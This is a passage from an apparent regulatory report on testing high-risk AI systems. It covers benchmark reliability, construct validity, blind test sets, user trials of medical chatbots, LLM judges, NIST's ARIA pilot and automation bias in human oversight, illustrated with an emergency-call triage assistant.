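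In January 2026, NIST also released for comment a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on running such tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results. It is aimed mainly at technical staff, but NIST also expects buyers of AI systems to benefit from better reports.

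*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the main recommendations, which are sensible. Evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or by proxy. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the test. They should also consider carefully whether to give a system internet access during a test, because it may look up the answers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less suited to tasks that involve human judgement or a person working with the system. The call assistant is only partly suited to this kind of testing, because dispatchers can verify its rankings but the test leaves out the call-taker who reads them.

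The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The International Network nevertheless built its own guide on the draft. NIST has also issued drafts on other kinds of testing. One of these drafts, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a method for designing assessments around an organisation's own use of AI, which may suit high-risk systems better than guidance on benchmarks for language models.

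Some critics of AI 800-2 wanted it to address discrimination directly. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by the US National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups, calls for tests of unequal treatment and separate results for each legally protected group. For high-stakes uses, it also calls for human review and field testing alongside benchmarks. The alliance had applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. They also noticed that a test can stop working if a company withdraws the model that grades the answers. The critics' point about discrimination seems right for high-risk systems, because an evaluator could follow good general advice on statistics and never check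 whether the system treats one group worse than another.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises a related problem, that readers without technical training, such as insurers and certifiers, may rely on the scores. Researchers at Princeton University objected that the NIST draft gives too little attention to whether a system performs consistently.

### Consistency over repeated runs

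Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input. If an assistant handles 90% of 1,000 test calls correctly, it may fail on the same 100 calls in every run or on a different 100 each time. One run cannot distinguish these cases, and they need different remedies. If the assistant always fails on whispered calls, the company can send those straight to a call-taker, but no such rule is possible if any call can fail on any day.

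*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. It also recommends that testers reword the instructions, simulate technical faults, ask the system how confident it is, and record how serious each failure is. The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary.

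Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap in much newer models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The team asked 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The team estimated that, if asked each question in a group four times, these five models would have an average chance of 85.8% of getting all 16 answers right.

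Some of this fall is expected because all 16 answers have to be right. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

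A caller to the emergency centre makes one call and gets one ranking, so the expected number of errors still depends on single-try accuracy. The 86% figure does not mean that 14% of answers were wrong. The benchmark also overstates everyday error rates, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People are not perfectly consistent either, and individual human testers got 91% of the original questions right.

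The repeated runs show more clearly the weaknesses that a high average hides. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although there were few errors on the other three variants. A test with only one version of each emergency could easily miss such a weakness. For the call assistant, the company should therefore play each critical call several times, in several wordings and voices, and report how often the ranking changes.

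### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its users think it measures. Suppose a test of assistants that rank emergency calls by urgency uses recordings in which most callers with life-threatening emergencies are screaming. An assistant that responds mainly to loudness would score well and very consistently, with a narrow margin of error, but it would put a whispering caller last. Adding more recordings of the same kind would only make the misleading score more precise.

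Caban describes several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The tester can ask whether the items cover the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. For the assistant, that means including callers who whisper, speak through a relative or play down their symptoms. The score should also agree with other measures of the same thing, such as what the ambulance crew found, and should not vary with unrelated features such as loudness. The most valuable check is whether the score predicts results in real use, but for a new system those results do not yet exist.

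Well-known benchmarks have failed much simpler checks. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks about airline bookings. A provider can guard against this by running very simple methods through its own test. If ranking calls by loudness, or leaving them in order of arrival, scores nearly as well as the assistant, the test is a poor measure of how well a system judges urgency.

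Conversations are also difficult to test because a recording cannot answer the assistant's questions, so testers often use a language model to play the user. Caban reports that when these simulated users were compared with real people on customer-service tasks, the measured success of AI agents varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American English. Tests of the call assistant with real people would have to check the results for callers with different accents.

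Caban argues that such weaknesses compound. If the tasks retain 70% of the validity, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, the whole test retains at most 42%. The formula is a useful warning, but nobody can yet measure all three numbers. Caban could not calculate the value for grading in any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, and describes the formula as a heuristic.

The International Network warns that automation may lead evaluators to shift towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily and away from those they care about. This matters more when a score serves as legal evidence because, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out, frameworks such as the AI Act do not prescribe a particular benchmark.

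### Leaked items and blind tests

A test item loses its value once the system has learned the answer. This can happen unintentionally when people copy public benchmarks onto websites and developers later train models on text from those sites. In the call centre, two people might report the same fire, and the company might use one call for training and the other for testing. To avoid this, the company should split the recordings by incident rather than by call.

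Suppose the assistant has already seen 200 of the 1,000 test calls and gets all of them right, while its accuracy on the other 800 is 85%. Its overall score will be 88%. The margin of error doesn't account for this inflation, because it is calculated as if all the calls were new.

A company can also get a misleadingly high score by using the same test too often. If it tests 20 versions that each have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors, the best will score nearly 92% on 1,000 calls by luck alone. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The company should choose between versions on one set of calls and use a fresh set for the final test.

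The usual protection is a blind test set, which the system's developers never see. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations about mental health, also withholds test material, because otherwise it would be hard to tell real improvement from familiarity with the test.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a public programme of blind tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit either a model to be tested or a private dataset with a task. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, scores them all the same way, and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

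AITE began with results from only one model. NIST (2026) plans to expand AITE in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, but its road map gives no dates for them. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a result is not an endorsement of a product.

The arrangement still has a clear advantage over a provider's private test, because someone with no stake in the result holds the data and does the scoring. But outsiders cannot check the secret items for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. None of the first tasks involves ranking emergency calls. A group of call centres could get some of the same protection by keeping several thousand recordings secret from all suppliers and testing each new version on them before buying it.

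## What do tests with people find that automated tests miss?

Even a test on a secret set of recordings leaves out the people who will use the system. A caller has to describe the emergency, and a call-taker has to understand the assistant's output and act on it. A system may do well on prepared test items but much worse when ordinary people supply the information and interpret the answers. In a large British test of medical advice, three chatbots did well when tested alone but did not measurably help their users.

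### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

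The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online platform and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used one language model each (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

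When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate at a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

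The control group did better than the people using chatbots, so the experiment provides no evidence that these chatbots improved on a web search. The fall from 95% to 34% could not show this by itself, because the chatbots could still have been useful if people without one had managed only 20%.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their results with the full text. Users had often left out something important. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in just seven of those. People without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could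 be the cause, which limited the answers they could get.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Much of the remaining loss happened after the model had answered. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in barely a third of users' final answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. An automated scorer that looks for a relevant condition anywhere in the output would count a conversation as a success even if the user's final answer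 was wrong.

A chatbot can ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, but the user may still overlook its main recommendation, so the chatbot also has to make that hard to miss.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Automated tests would not have given a reliable warning of users' difficulties. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matched questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts and listed possible answers, which are the tasks that users found difficult.

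The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their choices of action were also much too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing an action, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but anyone who wants to replace people with simulations needs evidence of a clear relationship between simulated and human results.

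Testers can make simulated patients less cooperative. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) ran 1,273 exam cases as conversations with six older models. When the simulated patient described the case fairly, the models scored within 6 percentage points of their ordinary exam results. When the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points, although the other facts were still in the conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. Such simulations can reveal a weakness with little effort, but they can't show how many real patients behave this way.

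Some automated tests assume that users will describe their problems at length and in full. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a language model wrote the messages, with instructions to include every clinical fact needed to judge the urgency. Their median length was 564 words. Few people in a mental health crisis are likely to write that much or leave nothing out.

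A scripted test can also underrate a system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the tool to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five other models with exam-style and patient-style messages and found that the format affected how often the models failed. Their patient-style messages were still part of a prepared test, so neither study establishes how such tools perform when worried people write their own messages.

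### Tests that imitate clinical work

Benchmarks that imitate clinical tasks fall between exam questions and tests with real users. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025, of which 21 test knowledge, 15 test practice and three combine the two. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but only 45% to 69% on practice tests and 40% to 50% on safety tasks.

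The review supports the view that passing a medical exam is poor evidence of readiness for clinical use. It does not measure how much performance drops between knowledge tests and practice tests, because the score ranges come from different benchmarks with different scoring rules. Part of the gap may exist because the practice tests are harder, and newer models may have narrowed it. The practice tests can also leave out real users. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, models respond to 5,000 simulated conversations, and a scorer compares the responses with criteria written by doctors. Gong and colleagues found that ten of the 39 benchmarks did not report their methods fully enough for a complete quality assessment.

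### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. The participants were paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. Real patients might describe their own bodies in more detail, or think less clearly because of pain and fear. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how current products perform. The cause of the failures is likely to persist in newer models, because even an excellent model cannot take account of a symptom that nobody has mentioned, although its questions may prompt users to mention more of them.

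No published trial seems to have repeated the whole experiment with the leading models of late 2026. The closest is a Chinese trial with a target of 6,360 adults, described in a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025). Participants judged one of 48 scenarios, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and then answered again, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved. The trial ended in July 2025, but the record contains no results. Another trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants to compare a standard chatbot with a more structured one. Its designers want people to describe their symptoms more completely and misread the advice less often.

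Google researchers have shown that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their real symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information. The team checked the chatbot's suggestions against diagnoses that some participants reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. In a separate comparison of 517 cases, clinicians ranked the chatbot's list of diagnoses above those of two other clinicians more than half the time, without knowing who had written each list.

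That is good evidence for interviewing users, but the researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not the user's decision. A user could receive an accurate list and still choose the wrong item, as many did in the Oxford experiment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Other recent user tests measure opinions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people tried two chatbots and said the one that asked for more context was more helpful. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults, compared two structured assistants with a basic chatbot. Users of the structured assistants more often felt ready for their appointment, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before anyone could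 know whether their appointments went better.

The clearest contrary result comes from users with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students with a language model reached the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The trial had only 68 participants, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Medical students probably know better than the public which findings to report and which suggestions to reject, although wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. The cases also left plenty of room for improvement, since no student without a model solved the first one.

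Outside medicine, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the help beginners get from a model with laboratory work also varies by task. The results are compatible if the benefit depends on who uses the system and for what. A provider should therefore test with its intended users. For example, a system meant for frightened callers should not be tested with experienced dispatchers in their place.

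### How reliable are human ratings?

Human evaluation often means asking experts to rate a system's answers, but these ratings have their own errors, including disagreement between raters. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues had experts and non-experts judge 94 answers from ChatGPT, and the two groups agreed on only 34%. A provider could get a very different result by changing who rates the answers.

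Raters may also like an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five hospital doctors rated answers to their own difficult cases. The doctors first questioned three AI tools themselves, knowing which tool they were using. For a second set of cases, researchers obtained the answers and hid their source. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. The doctors' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

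Hiding the source is still worthwhile, because it is easy and removes an obvious source of bias. The study may have missed an effect, since both the cases and the person questioning the AI changed between the stages, and either change could have masked one. With 25 cases per stage, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a point on the five-point scale, if ratings varied as widely as the researchers assumed. The finding about citations is more useful to a regulator, because it gives a reason to distrust satisfaction scores as evidence of accuracy.

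Expert review is also slow. Breda and colleagues needed more than 250 hours of clinicians' time for 517 cases, or about half an hour per case. At that pace, reviewing the 3,000 failure-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 1,450 hours. Tests with ordinary users can be much cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the time of the doctors and researchers.

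With that many participants, the margin of error for each group's success rate was about 4 percentage points. It would have been about 17 points with 30 responses per group, often too wide to distinguish a helpful chatbot from a harmful one. But adding participants does not make up for a narrow set of scenarios, because a thousand people reading the same ten stories still provide evidence about only ten medical situations.

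### Automated judges and physicians

Using a language model to score another system's answers could make expert review affordable. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, compared such a judge with physicians at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They used 1,285 real exchanges between 112 patients and an assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians assessed each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if needed. The judge then applied the same criteria, with access to approved medical guidance.

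| Physicians' verdict | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge's verdict matched the physicians' in 93.4% of cases. On the researchers' more detailed classification, agreement was 93.1%, and 0.85 after correcting for chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a similar statistic for decisions about release. The assistant's overall accuracy was 71.1% according to the judge's verdicts and 72.2% according to the physicians'.

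That average looks so accurate partly because the judge made mistakes in opposite directions, which cancelled out. It accepted 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered incorrect, or about one in ten, and rejected 50 good ones. Whether accepting those 35 is tolerable depends on what was wrong with them, since a missing detail about bathing matters less than a failure to recognise a blood clot. The researchers found that the judge often rejected good answers because the advice was not specific enough. They did not give a similar breakdown for the bad answers it accepted, which matter more for safety.

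The assistant and the judge also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the judge as an aid to physicians. They also cite research by Williams and colleagues in which the best automated judge matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria. Good agreement on one task in one hospital group does not justify trusting a judge elsewhere without a new comparison with human evaluators.

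It would be sensible for physicians to read everything the judge rejects, plus a random sample of what it accepts. In the Mayo Clinic data, physicians who read only the 372 rejected answers would have found 322 of the 357 errors and avoided 71% of the reading. A random sample of 100 accepted answers would have contained about four more errors, enough for the team to see that the judge was missing some.

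Human raters remain necessary even for very capable models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases.

### ARIA: three kinds of test on the same application

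NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines automated tests with tests by people. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks claimed abilities with fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use the application for ordinary tasks. ARIA's field testing is closer to a user trial than to field validation, because the testers follow instructions in a test environment.

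Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. An application that had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot stood in for one that guards confidential information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid stating false information confidently. Trained assessors labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

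NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the applications had different tasks, but within each row the type of test made a large difference. The travel planner seemed almost free of risk until people used it, which shows that automated tests can miss a problem. They can also exaggerate one. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which put several dietary traps into one conversation, as ordinary users may rarely do.

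Assessors and users also disagreed. For ordinary use of the television guide, the users' answers produced a risk score of 5.00, while the assessors' labels produced 3.58. For the other two applications, the assessors saw more risk than the users. The assessors could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. When NIST asked them, they answered "no" 445 times, "yes" 185 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. These figures predate calibration, the step meant to make assessors apply the same standard.

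The pilot demonstrates a method and is too small to support conclusions about AI systems in general. The fixed test of the television guide had just three prompts, and the example scores have no margins of error. NIST is still working on how to measure the uncertainty. ARIA is also not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. ARIA's most useful idea for regulators is to report the three results separately. The overall score in each of these examples equals the worst of the three, which is cautious, but readers cannot tell from it whether the fault appeared with fixed prompts, attackers or ordinary users.

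### Which questions need people?

Automated tests can check most things about the system alone, such as whether an update has brought back an old fault. Tests with people are needed to find out what someone tells the system, understands from it or does next. For the call assistant, volunteers could read a scenario, ring the automated voice and describe the emergency in their own words. The company would learn how often volunteers leave out the decisive symptom and whether the assistant asks for it. Call-takers could then work a simulated shift with the resulting queue. The main result should be how long each life-threatening call waits for an answer, compared with a similar shift without the assistant.

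Even a small test with volunteers is worthwhile before a larger one. If a question from the automated voice confuses one caller in ten, there is a 96% chance that it will confuse at least one of 30 volunteers. For a problem that affects one caller in a thousand, the chance is only 3%, so testers have to rely mainly on automated tests to find rare failures.

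## Can a human overseer catch the errors that testing missed?

A fault that affects one emergency caller in a thousand may go undetected in both the recordings and the simulated shifts. Once the assistant is in use, the remaining safeguard is a call-taker who notices that it has placed a caller with a heart attack behind one with a sprained ankle. Overseers catch some errors, but in experiments they also follow wrong advice and overturn right advice. If a system is already accurate, they can introduce more errors by overturning correct outputs than they fix.

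### What the law asks of providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

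The provider builds some safeguards into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. For the call assistant, the provider might build a button that returns the queue to order of arrival and specify a minimum number of call-takers per shift. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

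The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. The objection is fair, because a provider could plausibly claim to have met the duty by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning didn't change how anyone worked.

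### Why keep a person in charge?

A call-taker knows things that the assistant doesn't. They may realise that three callers from the same street are describing one gas leak, or know that an address belongs to a care home, where a "fall" often means a broken hip. A call-taker can also take over when the assistant breaks down. Finally, people can be held responsible. A bereaved family can demand an explanation from the call centre, which gives staff who may have to provide it a reason to check the assistant's output.

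Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer can do this by taking over from a failing system or by catching individual errors. The most demanding goal is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

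*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A call-taker with forty people waiting at three in the morning has the power to reorder the queue, but may be too tired to use it well and may not have time to read the transcripts.

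An overseer who takes over from an AI system also needs skills that can fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

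### When does oversight reduce errors?

Suppose the assistant assigns an urgency level to 10,000 calls and gets 500 (5%) wrong. Call-takers correct 40% of these errors, leaving 300. They also wrongly override 2% of the 9,500 correct levels, adding 190 errors. The total is now 490, ten fewer than before the call-takers' review.

The company then improves the assistant until only 1% of its levels are wrong. The same call-takers correct 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly change 198 of the 9,900 correct levels. That leaves 258 errors, more than twice the 100 the assistant would have made alone.

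To find the general condition, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides:

error rate after oversight = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Oversight lowers the error rate only if the corrections outnumber the new errors:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, or *d*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

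For these call-takers, *d*/*w* is 0.40/0.02 = 20. The ratio they need rises steeply as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 calls | Errors after oversight | *d*/*w* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 780 | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 490 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 258 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 206 | 999 |

The condition is equivalent to *e* > *w*/(*d* + *w*), so these call-takers break even when the assistant's error rate is 4.8%. If that rate were below about 2%, they would add more errors than they removed even if they corrected every one of the assistant's errors, because they override 2% of correct levels.

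At the 1% error rate, oversight still reduces total harm if the errors that call-takers correct are on average at least five times as severe as the errors they introduce (198/40 ≈ 5). That is quite plausible if they mostly move cardiac arrests up from the bottom of the queue and mostly err by moving minor injuries up a few places. The calculation assumes that *d* and *w* stay the same when the system improves. Both have to be measured, because call-takers who rarely see a mistake will probably override the system less often, which lowers *w*, but may also stop looking for mistakes, which lowers *d*.

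### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
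|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so the middle column doesn't measure unaided performance, and the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Even the very experienced group departed from correct suggestions 17.7% of the time, though some of these departures may have been reasonable disagreements about neighbouring categories. By the formula above, this group's review would improve on the suggestions only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced group, more than half would have to be wrong. Sánchez adds that the planted error rate of 30% far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is therefore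 better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in practice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 scans of brain arteries both with and without AI, so their unaided readings serve as a baseline. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of these scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave just 30 readings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that experience protects readers from the AI's errors.

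A larger crossover experiment gives a more favourable picture of oversight. Forty clinicians read the same 200 knee scans with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, to look for a torn ligament. In 8,000 readings, correct AI advice corrected 833 errors, while wrong advice turned 132 correct diagnoses into errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the experiment as an example of the Act's awareness duty failing, because automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI. However, the total number of those errors was small.

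In the same data, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings and the unaided clinicians in 12.8%, but clinicians with AI were wrong in only 3.6%. The clinicians with AI reached the correct diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong, and overrode fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. In the formula, this gives a ratio *d*/*w* of around 100, when about 10 would have been enough. Their task was far easier than sorting a queue of emergencies, because they were answering one narrow question and could see the patient's history and the AI's confidence. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought that the AI had misled them.

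Overseers may find it harder still to notice what a system has left out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Ranking an emergency at the bottom of the queue is a similar error, since nothing on the screen draws attention to the case.

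### Experiments with language models

In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked on six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that half of the physicians received on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The training did not prevent the loss of accuracy. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

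In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 difficult consultations. The researchers randomly chose whether a doctor saw the AI's suggestions. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without, although the doctors without AI could not look anything up. Consultations with AI took 10.7% longer. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

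In this trial, the AI also produced suggestions in consultations where doctors couldn't see them, which shows how often doctors make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who hadn't seen it did so 38.8% of the time, because some cases are difficult for both doctors and the AI. The difference of 17 percentage points suggests that doctors relied too much on the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

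The form of an AI's advice may also affect how well human overseers catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a ranked list of five possibilities clearly raised accuracy. When the first item on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, but they followed a wrong bare diagnosis only 25% to 31% of the time.

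It is too early to conclude that explanations make people better overseers. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis in its list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. The rates for following wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format.

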